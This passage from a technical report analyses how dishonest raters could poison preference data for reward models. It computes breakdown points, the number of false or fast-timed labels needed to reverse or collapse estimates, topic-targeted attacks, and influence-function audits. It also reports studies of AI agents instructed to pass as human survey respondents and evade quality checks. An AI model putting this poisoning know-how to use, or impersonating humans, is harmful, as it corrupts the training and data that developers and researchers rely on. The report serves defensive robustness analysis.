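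Assigning tasks at random makes it hard for colluding raters to control a comparison, even if they have several accounts. In MultiPref, four of 227 crowdworkers judged each comparison. If ten workers (4% of the total) colluded, all four judges would be colluders in about one in 500,000 comparisons (own calculation, assuming random assignment). A platform that lets people pick their tasks loses this protection.

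The agreement filter in the HelpSteer datasets is about as strict. It drops pairs whose ratings disagree widely or average near zero, so a pair with three or more ratings gets through only if the three closest grades all favour the same answer (own derivation). A dishonest rater therefore needs two others to make the same mistake to create a false label.

A dishonest rater can still get true labels deleted. When only three people judge a pair, one vote for the other answer always removes the pair from reward model training. In HelpSteer3, Wang, Zeng and colleagues made deletion even easier by removing every sample that even one rater had marked "neither response is valid". If 1% of all ratings were false claims of this kind, spread at random, between 3% and 5% of the pairs would be deleted (own calculation). An attacker could also aim these false claims at a single topic. The effective share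 doesn't measure this influence, because deleted pairs have no weight.

A high reliability score is the hardest weight for a dishonest rater to gain, because the rater must first give honest labels that improve the model. The effort depends on how many honest labels the score requires and how quickly it falls once the rater starts lying.

### Can people fake these signals in practice?

The closest evidence comes from online surveys, where researchers worry about AI agents answering in place of people. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to 3,242 people and to AI agents built from nine combinations of language model and browser software, running each combination 40 times. They told every agent to pose as a human of a given age and sex.

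Written answers distinguished the agents from the people far better than response times or ratings from 0 to 10, which did little to separate them. Some commercial agents were still easy to spot by their timing. One typically spent less than a tenth of a second on most of its text boxes. Open models running on a local computer came closer to human timing than the commercial agents did, although nobody had tuned them for it, but their written answers were the least human.

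Every agent failed at least one of the study's checks, but no single check reliably caught them all. Faking a survey cost only electricity with the open models, once they were running, and between 4 cents and $1.81 with the others. All but the most expensive cost less than the £0.75 each human participant earned.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks over 6,000 trials. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such warnings exaggerate the threat and conflate separate risks. They have a stake in the question, since one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. But Rilla and colleagues also cite estimates that few respondents on most platforms are agents so far.

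In the experiments for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Google's Gemini agent refused to fill in the survey in all 90 trials, after reading in the consent form that the survey required human answers. The agents that did take part left distinctive patterns of mouse and keyboard events.

Anyone with a good home computer can therefore produce plausible timing and self-reports. However, the studies measured whether agents could pass for people, which is a different aim from earning a high weight, and answering a survey is easier than carefully comparing two long answers. Earning a high weight is simpler in one respect, because a human can click early or choose the top grade without any software.

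The written justifications that HelpSteer and MultiPref require look useful against agents, because the agents revealed themselves in open text. Their drawback is that they also lengthen the recorded response times.

### Why a weight that helps with honest raters can backfire

The NVIDIA team expects strong preferences to contain fewer errors, but this applies to raters who are trying to get the answer right. A dishonest rater can grade a preference as strong regardless of how much the answers differ.

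Suppose honest raters are wrong on 30% of their "slightly better" labels, 15% of their "better" labels and 5% of their "much better" labels. These error rates are invented, but the mix of grades is the one estimated above for HelpSteer2. Wrong labels then make up 19% of the data but only 15% of the weight under the scaled loss, so the argument holds.

If 5% of all labels come from raters who always call the worse answer "much better", the accuracy of "much better" labels drops from 95% to 76%, while "better" labels are still 85% accurate (own calculation). The grade with the highest weight is then no longer the most accurate. A developer who had measured accuracy in a pilot with honest raters would have no reason to suspect the change.

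Weighting can still help when few labels are dishonest. With 5% dishonest labels, wrong labels make up 23% of the data and 22% of the weight, so the scaled loss still does slightly better than an unweighted one. It starts to do worse at about 8%. A weight ratio of 10 leaves much less room for dishonest labels. With just 1% of them, weighting would have to cut the honest raters' errors from 19% of their weight to 12% to break even.

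These totals also make weighting look better than it is, because they are calculated as if honest mistakes and coordinated lies were equally harmful. In the example with 5% dishonest labels, the scaled loss reduces the scattered errors but increases the dishonest group's share of the weight from 5% to 8%.

Timing is an uncertain guide to accuracy even among honest people. Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Behavior Prediction*, studied Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who labelled conversations. They treated very short working times as a possible sign of inattention, which is the opposite of the drift-diffusion reading. They also found that workers with the platform's Master's qualification were both faster and more consistent, so speed can reflect skill too.

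One of their methods multiplies a classifier's output by the average working time divided by the maximum. Their times ran from 5 to 10,477 seconds, with a mean of 297. If a developer weighted individual labels in proportion to working time, a label from a rater who left a task open for the longest recorded time would count about 35 times as much as one that took the average time (own calculation). So giving slower labels more weight, instead of faster ones, would still let raters gain influence by faking their timing.

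### A few busy raters

Weight and volume multiply each other. Let V be the number of labels per dishonest rater divided by the number per honest rater. Then

dishonest weight / honest weight = (dishonest raters / honest raters) × V × A.

The share of labels one person can contribute depends on the size of the workforce. More than 6,400 people labelled HelpSteer3, so about 64 average raters would produce 1% of its labels. In MultiPref, two or three would produce that share. But some workers can do far more than the average. In the data that Ng and colleagues used, the number of tasks a worker had completed ranged from 1 to 3,747.

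HelpSteer3 has 40,476 pairs with three to five ratings each, which makes about 121,000 to 202,000 ratings in total. A person who contributed 3,747 of them would supply 2% to 3% of the total, compared with roughly 0.015% for an average rater. If that share were 3%, counting this person's ratings 1.7 times as much as everyone else's would give them 5% of the total weight, and counting them 10 times as much would give them 24% (own calculation). These figures apply to a method that uses every rating separately. The HelpSteer filter would stop most of the false labels unless other raters agreed with them.

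A developer can notice such a person only by recording who gave each label. The estimator in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* needs no rater identifiers, which helps with privacy and with old datasets that lack them. But without identifiers, a thousand very fast labels from one account look the same as one from each of a thousand people.

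## What share of raters can break the estimate?

The effective share measures how much of the total weight dishonest raters hold, but not how much they need to break the estimate. Statisticians measure that with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to make an estimate arbitrarily wrong.

### Means, medians and weights

Donoho and Huber introduced the version for finite samples in 1983. As Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, state it, someone takes n data points and replaces k of them with any values at all. Then

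breakdown point = (smallest k that can move the estimate infinitely far) / n.

Suppose five raters score an answer 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The mean is 5.4 and the median is 5. If the last rater enters 1,000 instead of 7, the mean rises to 204 and the median stays at 5. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of false scores that can move it without limit. For the mean, one false score is enough, so its breakdown point is 1/n, or one in five here. For the median, three of the five scores must be false, and in large samples its breakdown point is one half.

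The median is robust because a single score has limited influence on it, however extreme the score is. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the breakdown point is also one half for a wider family of estimators, in which a data point's influence grows with its distance from the estimate, but only up to a limit.

Weights lower this threshold. A weighted median is the value with half of the total weight on either side, so it breaks when dishonest raters hold half the weight. Setting the effective share εA/(εA + 1 − ε) equal to one half gives

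ε = 1 / (1 + A).

Without extra weight (A = 1), dishonest raters need 50% of the labels to break the estimate. They need 25% at A = 3, 9.1% at A = 10 and 2% at A = 50 (own calculation). With 100 labels and a weight ratio of 3, 25 false labels weigh as much as the 75 honest ones.

These are shares of labels. As a share of raters, the threshold is 1/(1 + VA), where each dishonest rater gives V times as many labels as an honest one and each of those labels gets A times the weight. If dishonest raters give seven times as many labels at three times the weight, 4.5% of raters are enough to break the estimate (own calculation).

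### Why the classical definition fits choices badly

A rater who chooses between two answers cannot enter an extreme value such as 1,000. The share of votes for an answer always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can move it infinitely far. The score gap in the Bradley-Terry model can become infinite, but not in the way the definition describes.

Suppose seven of ten raters choose A and three choose B. The fitted gap is 0.85 in favour of A. If someone changes the three votes for B to A, making the vote unanimous, the fitted gap becomes infinite. By the classical definition, the estimate has broken down at 30% corruption, although A still ranks first. If someone instead changes three of the votes for A to B, the gap becomes −0.41 and the wrong answer ranks first, but this is not a breakdown under that definition because the gap is still finite (own calculation).

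In 1957, Ford worked out the general condition for Bradley-Terry scores to be finite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain it with sports teams. Finite scores exist only if there is no way to split the teams into two groups so that one group won every game between them. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, describe a network in which an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser. The scores are finite and unique if and only if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other.

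If A beat B and B beat C, with no other comparisons, no path leads back from C to A, and the fit keeps improving as the scores move apart without limit. Adding one label, C over A, closes the loop and makes all the scores finite. A single false label can therefore turn infinite estimates into finite ones, whereas a single outlier can make a mean arbitrarily large. Any nonzero weight has the same effect on Ford's condition, because a label with a weight of 0.01 still adds an arrow. A filter that deletes labels, however, can remove arrows that the condition depends on.

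Most preference data for language models would fail the condition if every answer had its own independent score, since a typical pair of answers gets one label and neither answer appears again. Reward models avoid this by computing the score from features of the text, which many answers share. That turns the Bradley-Terry model into logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from measured features. The scores can still grow without limit if some combination of features predicts every label correctly, which might well happen with a large network. Stopping the training early or penalising large scores keeps them finite.

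A penalty of this kind also gives the estimate a high breakdown point, but this guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, not that it is close to the truth. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, analyse a logistic regression with k features, n data points and a penalty on large scores. Its breakdown point is 1 − k/n, so with 10 features and 10,000 data points, someone could replace 99.8% of the data without driving the estimate to infinity. They also point out that a rule that always returns zero, whatever the data, has a perfect breakdown point of 1.

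One of the published replies, *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, suggests the more useful test of how much contamination makes an estimate "totally uninformative or unusable". By that standard, an estimate of zero can also be a failure, because a reward model whose feature coefficients are all zero gives every answer the same score.

### Collapse to zero

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model*, showed that logistic regression fails in this way when someone adds false data points to a sample instead of replacing good ones. No fixed number of additions can drive a finite estimate to infinity, but two well-placed additions per feature can push all the coefficients as close to zero as the attacker likes. With 10 features and 10,000 honest data points, 20 additions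 would be enough, which is 0.2% of the data (own calculation).

The proof relies on the log loss. When all the coefficients are zero, every data point has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The attacker adds data points with an enormous value of one feature, once with each outcome. If the coefficient for that feature is noticeably different from zero, the model predicts one of the two outcomes with near certainty, and the loss on the point with the opposite outcome exceeds the total loss that all the other data would have with zero coefficients. The best fit therefore has a coefficient close to zero for that feature.

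Croux and colleagues added one observation to a classic medical dataset with 39 observations and two features, whose coefficients were initially 5.2 and 4.6. As they moved the added point further out on the side where its label was wrong, both coefficients shrank towards zero, and the share of correctly classified observations could fall close to 50%, no better than guessing. An equally remote point with the right label did no harm. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) gives a similar demonstration with 5 and then 10 outliers. It adds that methods which select features by shrinking weak coefficients to zero can then discard a feature that matters.

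This kind of collapse is harder to notice than an explosion. Croux and colleagues observe that standard errors, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, grow without limit when a logistic estimate explodes but not when it shrinks to zero.

The result applies only partly to raters. The dangerous points combine a wrong label with extreme feature values, and a rater who chooses between two given answers controls only the label. A rater who also writes the prompts has some influence over the features. An unlimited metadata weight would substitute for extreme features, because a label's pull on the coefficients is proportional to both its weight and the difference in features. Two opposite labels on the same ordinary pair, both with a huge weight, would force the reward gap between the two answers towards zero (own derivation).

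Unlimited weights also remove the guarantee against explosion, which holds when a fixed number of points are added and each counts once. Suppose 100 honest labels split 70 to 30 in favour of A. A single false label for B produces a tie if its weight is 40 and a gap of −5.0 if its weight is 10,000. A larger weight would widen the gap further, but slowly, because the gap grows with the logarithm of the weight (own calculation).

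### How much corruption for how much change?

When a reward model has limited weights, an attacker can usually aim more realistically to reverse the order of two answers than to push the estimate to infinity or exactly zero. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) defines a breakdown function that covers such goals. It gives the smallest share of the data that an attacker must change to move the result by at least a chosen amount δ. The ordinary breakdown point is the special case in which δ is infinite.

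Goibert and colleagues need the whole function because they study rankings. Two rankings of the same items differ most when every pair is in the opposite order, so the distance between them is always finite. Their main example is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the voters' rankings on the fewest pairs overall. For one distribution of votes over four items, changing less than 5% of it was enough to flip more than half of the pairs.

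That distribution illustrates the danger but is not typical. The same researchers found that a very small attack can change the consensus when voters are close to indifferent, but a large one is needed when they nearly all agree. When the votes were concentrated on two rankings that differed only in the order of two neighbouring items, a small attack could swap those items, while larger changes to the ranking required a large attack. They compare this with fake reviews, which can easily lift a product above its closest rivals.

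For a single pair of answers the function is easy to calculate. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer A, every dishonest rater chooses B, and the average weight of honest labels is 1 for both answers. The weight behind A is 0.7(1 − ε), and the weight behind B is 0.3(1 − ε) + εA. (The A in εA is the weight ratio.) The two are equal when

ε = m / (m + A),

where m is the honest margin, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Any larger share of dishonest labels reverses the order. The table gives this threshold for several honest majorities (own calculation):

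| Honest raters who prefer the first answer | A = 1 | A = 3 | A = 10 | A = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 28.6% | 11.8% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 44.4% | 21.1% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 9.1% | 2.0% |

The thresholds in the bottom row are the same as those for the weighted median, because dishonest raters need half the weight when honest raters vote unanimously. On the pair where 70% of honest raters agree, dishonest raters need 28.6% of the weight, whatever the weight ratio. They can reach that share with 11.8% of the labels at a weight ratio of 3, and with 3.8% at a ratio of 10.

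Smaller shifts take fewer dishonest labels. On the pair where 70% prefer A, halving the reward gap from 0.85 to 0.42 takes 13.7% of the labels without extra weight and 5.0% at a weight ratio of 3. Fully reversing the gap, as if 70% had preferred B, takes 57.1% and 30.8% (own calculation). Halving the gap leaves the right answer ahead but weakens the signal that teaches the language model to prefer it.

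These figures are shares of dishonest raters and can't be compared directly with shares of flipped labels. On the 70% pair, flipping 20% of all the labels from A to B produces a tie, but dishonest raters must make up 28.6% of the pool to do the same, because they replace a cross-section of honest raters, some of whom would have chosen B anyway. Experiments that report the share of labels flipped should be read with this in mind, since an attacker who picks which labels to flip needs fewer of them.

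The formula uses the ratio of the attacker's weight to the honest raters' weight on the pair under attack, which can be well above the dataset average. Honest raters tend to grade close pairs as "slightly better" and clear ones as "much better". Under NVIDIA's scaled loss, a rater who always claims "much better" has about 1.7 times the average honest weight on HelpSteer2. The ratio rises to 3 on a close pair where every honest rater chooses "slightly better", so an attacker would need 3.2% of the labels to reverse a 55% majority. On a clear pair where they all choose "much better", the ratio is 1, and reversing a 90% majority would take 44.4% of the labels (own calculations). Weighting by strength of preference protects clear pairs and leaves close ones more exposed, though reversing a close pair usually does less harm.

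### A small share of the data, a large share of a topic

Dishonest raters' share of the labels on one pair can differ from their share of the whole dataset. The reward model learns from similar pairs together, so an attacker who cares about one subject only needs to outweigh the honest labels on that subject.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 honest labels, including 2,000 on one medical topic that favour cautious answers by 70 to 30. Suppose also that the reward model learns this topic separately from everything else. To produce a tie on the topic, an attacker must add 800 false labels without extra weight, 267 at a weight ratio of 3 or 80 at a ratio of 10. These are 0.8%, 0.27% and 0.08% of the enlarged dataset (own calculation), so an average over the whole dataset would barely change. In practice the reward model also learns from other topics, which could make the attack harder if they teach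 it that caution is good in general.

When the honest result is close, a very small share of votes can change it. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two language models. It ranks the models with a weighted Bradley-Terry model that counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of Arena votes whose removal would change the leading models. They found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first.

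Huang, Shen and colleagues used an approximation to find the influential votes, then confirmed that the ranking changed by removing those votes and fitting it again. The approximation may have missed smaller sets of votes that would also change the ranking. The study involved no attacker and no false votes, and it mainly shows that the top models were nearly level. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons, were much harder to change, which they attribute to expert raters and carefully written prompts.

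A dishonest rater could exploit the same weakness in reward-model data wherever one dissenting vote removes a comparison, provided the rater can recognise which comparisons are influential. The 0.003% figure does not carry over, however, because a leaderboard gives each language model a single score, while a reward model has to score an unlimited number of new answers.

### A response-time estimator that a single rater can break

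The thresholds so far assume a limit on the weight ratio. The response-time weight in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has no such limit, and the fastest answers also determine a setting shared by all the labels.

For one pair of options, the estimate of the group's average preference is

estimate = average of zᵢ × w(tᵢ),

where zᵢ is +1 or −1 for the choice and tᵢ is the decision time. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues give the weight as one infinite series divided by another:

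w(t) = Σ (c²/t − 1) e^(−c²/2t) / Σ ± c e^(−c²/2t).

Here c takes the values b, 3b, 5b and so on, the signs in the lower sum alternate, and b is the boundary, the amount of evidence at which people decide. When t is short, the exponential factors make every term after the first negligible. What remains is

w(t) ≈ b/t − 1/b,

which grows without limit as t approaches zero (own derivation). An average of numbers without a limit has the same weakness as the mean of the five scores, and its breakdown point is 1/n.

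The paper's simulations use a boundary of 1.25 and an average preference of 0.25. If all honest raters have exactly that preference, their average decision time is 1.5 units and their average weight is 0.83. To give the units a meaning, suppose that 1.5 units correspond to 30 seconds of deciding, with reading time already subtracted. The weights are then (own calculation):

| Decision time in units | In seconds | Weight |
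|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 124 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,249 |

With 5,000 honest labels, the sum used to compute the average is about 1,250, so one false label with a recorded time of 0.001 cancels nearly all of them. A slightly shorter time reverses the result. A person can't deliberately click that precisely, but a script submitting the answers could.

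Fifty false labels with a decision time of one second come close to the same result. They make up 1% of a dataset of 5,000, but each has about 29 times the weight of the average honest label. If the developer knows the true boundary, these false labels reduce the estimate from 0.25 to about 0.006 (own calculation).

In practice the developer does not know the boundary and has to estimate it from the same response times. The method first calculates

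L(λ) = average of e^(−λtᵢ)

and then sets

estimated boundary = [log L(λ) − log L(4λ)] / √(2λ), with λ = (log n)^(3/2).

With 5,000 labels, λ is 24.9. Then e^(−λt) is 0.29 for a label at t = 0.05 but about 10⁻¹⁶ for one at t = 1.5, so the fastest answers dominate the average.

These figures are this report's own calculations from the printed formulas, using the expected values of L for the honest labels. When all raters are honest, L(λ) is 0.00031, L(4λ) is 0.00000005 and the estimated boundary is 1.25, the correct value. If 1% of the answers come at t = 0.05, L(λ) rises to 0.0032, L(4λ) rises to 0.00007 and the estimated boundary falls to 0.54. Even one such answer among 5,000 lowers the estimate from 1.25 to 0.79.

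An estimated boundary that is too low changes everyone's weight. It implies that people decide on very little evidence, so an answer that took a normal amount of time looks like near-indifference. At an estimated boundary of 0.54, the average honest weight drops from 0.83 to about 0.05, while a label at t = 0.05 has a weight of 9, almost 200 times as much. If all fifty fast labels are false, the estimated preference is about −0.08 instead of 0.25, which reverses the order of the two options.

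The fast labels would badly distort the estimate even if the fifty raters clicked at random. With half choosing each option, their votes would cancel out, but the boundary estimate would still be 0.54 and the estimated preference would be about 0.01, one-twentieth of the true value. More data would not help if the share of fast labels stayed the same. With a million labels and 1% of them at t = 0.05, the estimated boundary would be 0.76.

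None of this contradicts the theorems of Echenique and colleagues, which assume honest raters whose decisions follow the drift-diffusion model. Under that model, with the settings used here, about one answer in 20 million would have a response time of 0.05 or less. Their proof that the estimator converges relies on the weight growing no faster than 1/t and on honest raters rarely answering very fast, but a dishonest rater can give as many very fast answers as they like.

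In an appendix to the paper, Echenique and colleagues prove that when raters differ in how cautious they are, the basic version of the boundary estimate tends towards the lowest boundary of anyone in the group. A small minority of hasty but honest raters can therefore set the boundary for everybody. The researchers suggest estimating it separately for groups that the developer can tell apart, such as raters who used different interfaces. That would confine the damage only if dishonest raters did not spread themselves across the groups.

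### What a minimum response time would change

The same appendix allows for a fixed delay before the decision begins. It estimates the delay from averages like L(λ), subtracts it from every response time and discards labels whose remaining time is below a small threshold. Very fast answers can defeat this trimming because the delay estimate depends on them too. Suppose 1% of the labels are false and all have exactly the same response time, well below that of any honest label. They dominate the averages, so the estimated delay equals their response time and the estimated boundary is almost zero. The threshold then discards the false labels, but the remaining honest labels have weights close to zero. The estimated preference therefore falls to zero, as in the logistic regressions of Croux and colleagues (own derivation).

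Careless participants cause this problem for psychologists who fit the drift-diffusion model. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, explain that one very short response can distort the estimated delay and, through it, the other parameters. Researchers commonly discard responses faster than 100 or 200 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues also trained neural networks to estimate the parameters, and substantially raised the networks' breakdown point by adding artificial outliers to the training data.

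A cutoff of 0.2 seconds, taken from quick laboratory tasks, would be far too low for comparing pages of text. In the example with 30-second decisions, a label made just after that cutoff has a weight of 124, about 150 times the honest average. Raising the cutoff to 4 seconds (0.2 units) would cap a label's weight at 6.6 times the honest average and discard only about 1% of honest labels (own calculation).

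However, the boundary estimate depends on those fast honest labels. If every rater is honest and the developer discards all decision times below 0.2 units, the estimated boundary rises from 1.25 to about 2.3 (own calculation). A developer who sets a minimum time high enough to limit the weights would therefore need another way to estimate the boundary.

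## How can the effect of a single weighted label be measured?

A breakdown point describes the worst that a group of dishonest raters can do. A developer may also want to know how much one label changes an otherwise sound model, and how much a high weight increases that change. Training the model with and without the label would answer this, but doing so for each of 100,000 labels would take 100,000 extra training runs.

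The influence function estimates the effect of a single weighted label from one trained model. It is the rate at which the fitted model changes as one data point gains a little weight. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and researchers have applied it to neural networks since 2017.

### Weight, contradiction and leverage

Suppose the reward model is a logistic regression, so that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Write θ for the coefficients and xᵢ for the features of the chosen answer in label i minus those of the rejected one. The model gives the recorded choice a probability of pᵢ = σ(θ·xᵢ). The slope of the label's weighted loss is then

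−wᵢ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢ.

At the best fit, the slopes of all the labels add up to zero. A new label upsets this balance, and the coefficients move until the sum is zero again. How far they have to move depends on how quickly the other slopes change along the way. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, measures this:

H = Σ wⱼ pⱼ (1 − pⱼ) xⱼxⱼᵀ, summed over all labels j.

With one feature, H is a number and we divide by it. With several, we multiply by its inverse:

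change in coefficients ≈ wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) × H⁻¹xᵢ.

Multiplying this by any other pair's feature difference z gives the change in that pair's score gap. This is the standard logistic regression result with the metadata weight added (own derivation).

The weight wᵢ multiplies the other factors. The factor 1 − pᵢ measures how strongly the label contradicts the model. It is close to 0 when the model gave the rater's choice a high probability and close to 1 when it gave that choice a low probability. The last factor, H⁻¹xᵢ, is large when few other labels involve the same features, because the data then constrain those features' coefficients only weakly.

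Statisticians measure how unusual a data point is by its leverage, which for a weighted label is

hᵢ = wᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the labels add up to the number of features. With 10 features and 10,000 labels, the average leverage is 0.001.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels on a common topic and 20 on a rare one, and the model learns the topics separately. On each topic, 70% of the labels favour the right answer. One false label changes the reward gap between the right and wrong answers by about −0.003 on the common topic and −0.17 on the rare one. If the false label has a weight of 3, the estimates are −0.01 and −0.5 (own calculation). In this example, an attacker gains far more by choosing the rare topic than by claiming a high weight, and can do both.

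As before, only relative weights matter: tripling every weight also triples H, and the two effects cancel.

### The pull of one false label under three losses

In the one-feature case, the size of the slope is the label's pull on the score gap. The table gives the pull of a false label graded "much better", depending on how far the model already favours the right answer (own calculation from the formulas of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues):

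| Model's gap in favour of the right answer | Ordinary loss | Margin loss (m = 3) | Scaled loss (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

A label's pull per unit of feature difference is at most 1 under the ordinary and margin losses, and at most 3 under the scaled loss. Under the margin loss, a false grade matters most when the model scores the two responses about equally, where it nearly doubles the pull. It makes almost no difference when the scores are far apart.

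The effect of a false label also depends on how strongly true labels pull the other way. On a pair where the model scores the right answer 3 higher than the wrong one, a true "much better" label has a pull of 0.05 under the ordinary loss, 0.14 under the scaled loss and 0.50 under the margin loss. A false label with the same grade pulls 20 times as hard as a true one under the ordinary and scaled losses, but only twice as hard under the margin loss (own calculation). True labels keep pulling under the margin loss because it requires a wider gap between the scores than the model has reached.

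### How accurate is the estimate?

The influence function is a linear approximation, so it is most accurate for small changes. For a single pair with 1,000 labels of weight 1, 700 favouring A and 300 favouring B, the fitted gap is 0.847 and the Hessian is 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 210. Each label for A contributes a pull of 0.3 towards A, and each label for B a pull of 0.7 towards B.

If 50 of the 700 raters who chose A choose B instead, the estimated drop in the gap is 50 × (0.3 + 0.7) / 210, or 0.238. Refitting with 650 labels against 350 gives a drop of 0.228. The table shows how the error grows if the 50 false labels also carry extra weight (own calculation):

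| Weight of each false label | Estimated drop | Actual drop | Gap after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.228 | 0.619 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.480 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 1.05 | −0.21 |
| 50 | 8.40 | 2.31 | −1.46 |

The estimate is 4% too high at a weight of 1, 19% too high at 3 and more than three times too high at 50. The estimate treats every unit of false weight as having the same effect as the first, but each unit has less effect than the one before. This is because the false labels contradict the fit less as it moves towards B, and they add to the total weight that resists further changes in the gap. For methods with large weights, such as those based on response time, the influence function can identify potentially harmful labels, but measuring the damage they do requires a refit.

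When a heavy label is already in the data, the influence function errs the other way and underestimates the label's effect. Suppose 14 labels favour A and 6 favour B, and one of the six has a weight of 10. The gap is −0.07, slightly in favour of B. The influence function predicts that removing the heavy label would raise the gap by 0.67, but the true rise is 1.10 (own calculation). The prediction is too low because the heavy label has already pulled the fit towards itself, which makes the label not very surprising under that fit.

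The one-step Newton approximation corrects the estimate by dividing it by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the label's leverage. The heavy label has a leverage of 0.34, which raises the estimate to 1.02, much closer to the true value. Labels with high metadata weights tend to have high leverage, so an audit of weighted data should include this correction.

### Dropping, adding and flipping labels

Many influence studies estimate the effect of removing a label, but a dishonest rater usually adds a false label or replaces a true one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives separate formulas for removing an example and adding one, which are equal in size and opposite in sign. Flipping a label combines the two, since it removes the true label and adds a false one.

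On the 700-to-300 pair, dropping one label for A lowers the gap by 0.0014, adding one for B lowers it by 0.0033, and flipping one from A to B lowers it by 0.0048. A flip has more than three times the effect of a drop, or eight times if the flipped label also has a weight of 3 (own calculation).

The distinction matters more for larger groups. To produce a tie on this pair, the influence function and an exact refit require the following numbers of labels (own calculation):

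| Action | Estimated number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Drop labels for A | 593 | 400 |
| Add labels for B | 254 | 400 |
| Flip labels from A to B | 178 | 200 |
| Flip labels from A to B, each with weight 3 | 74 | 100 |

The estimate overstates how hard it is to drop labels and understates how hard it is to add them. As the attack goes on, each dropped label is a larger share of the remaining labels for A, so its effect grows, while each added label is a smaller share of the labels for B, so its effect shrinks.

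An estimate can break down even when each label has only a small effect. If all 300 labels for B flipped to A, the influence function would predict that the gap grows by 1.43, but the gap would actually become infinite because the vote would be unanimous. The influence function gives only the slope at the current fit, so it can't be used to find where the estimate fails.

### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

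The study of Chatbot Arena by Huang, Shen and colleagues shows both the strength of influence functions and the need to check them. The leaderboard is a logistic regression in which each comparison has a feature of +1 for one language model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The study chose which votes to drop by using the influence function to approximate their effect on the difference between two models' scores. With about 50,000 votes, the whole check took under three minutes on a laptop.

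Two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) decided which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a far weaker model, so the votes contradicted the fit about as strongly as a vote can. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and its judgment differed from the human vote both times. This doesn't show that the votes were dishonest, but their large effect is consistent with the formula, in which a surprising label has the most influence.

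The result depended on which votes were dropped. When the researchers instead deleted a random 1% of the votes, nearly 600, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On each of the other datasets they tested, it stayed the same in all 100. The number of votes they had to drop also depended on the gap between the top two models. They had to drop 38 votes to change the leader after removing every comparison involving the second-placed model, and 63 after removing the next three models as well.

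The published formula for a vote's influence wrongly includes a factor of p(1 − p) (own derivation). This error doesn't affect the main results, because refitting confirmed all nine reported changes at the top of the ranking, one for each dataset. When the approximation misses an influential set of votes, the cause may be what statisticians call masking, where the votes have a large effect together but each looks unimportant alone.

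Huang, Shen and colleagues recommend making leaderboards less fragile by asking voters how confident they are, and note that the existing model could easily use the answers as weights. This might help if voters are honest, but a dishonest voter could claim full confidence in the kind of surprising vote that already has the most influence.

### Near-certain preferences

A contradicting label has an especially large effect on a pair that raters almost always judge the same way. If 999 of 1,000 labels favour A over C, one more label for C lowers the gap by 0.69, about 200 times as much as on the 700-to-300 pair (own calculation). The model's prediction for that pair falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%, but predictions for other pairs can change much more.

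Suppose 998 of 1,000 other labels favour B over C, and no rater has compared A with B directly. The fitted scores give A a 67% chance of beating B. Adding the one extra label for C over A, out of about 2,000 labels in total, lowers that chance to 50% (own calculation).

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analysed this sensitivity. Write p for the probability that A beats C and q for the probability that C beats B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate at which the probability of A beating B changes with p is

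q(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)².

When p = 0.99 and q = 0.02, the predicted probability that A beats B changes about 22 times as fast as p, so a change of a tenth of a percentage point in p shifts the prediction by about two points. In the paper's example, one model has learned p as 0.9999 and another as 0.9801, and the reported probabilities that A beats B are about 0.96 and 0.50. The paper's formula gives 0.995 for the first model (own calculation), so the gap is larger than reported.

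These examples look more dramatic in probabilities than in scores. A probability of 0.9801 corresponds to a score gap of 3.9, and 0.9999 to 9.2, so the two models already disagree widely about A and C. The formula correctly describes how such a disagreement spreads, but doesn't show how often training produces one.

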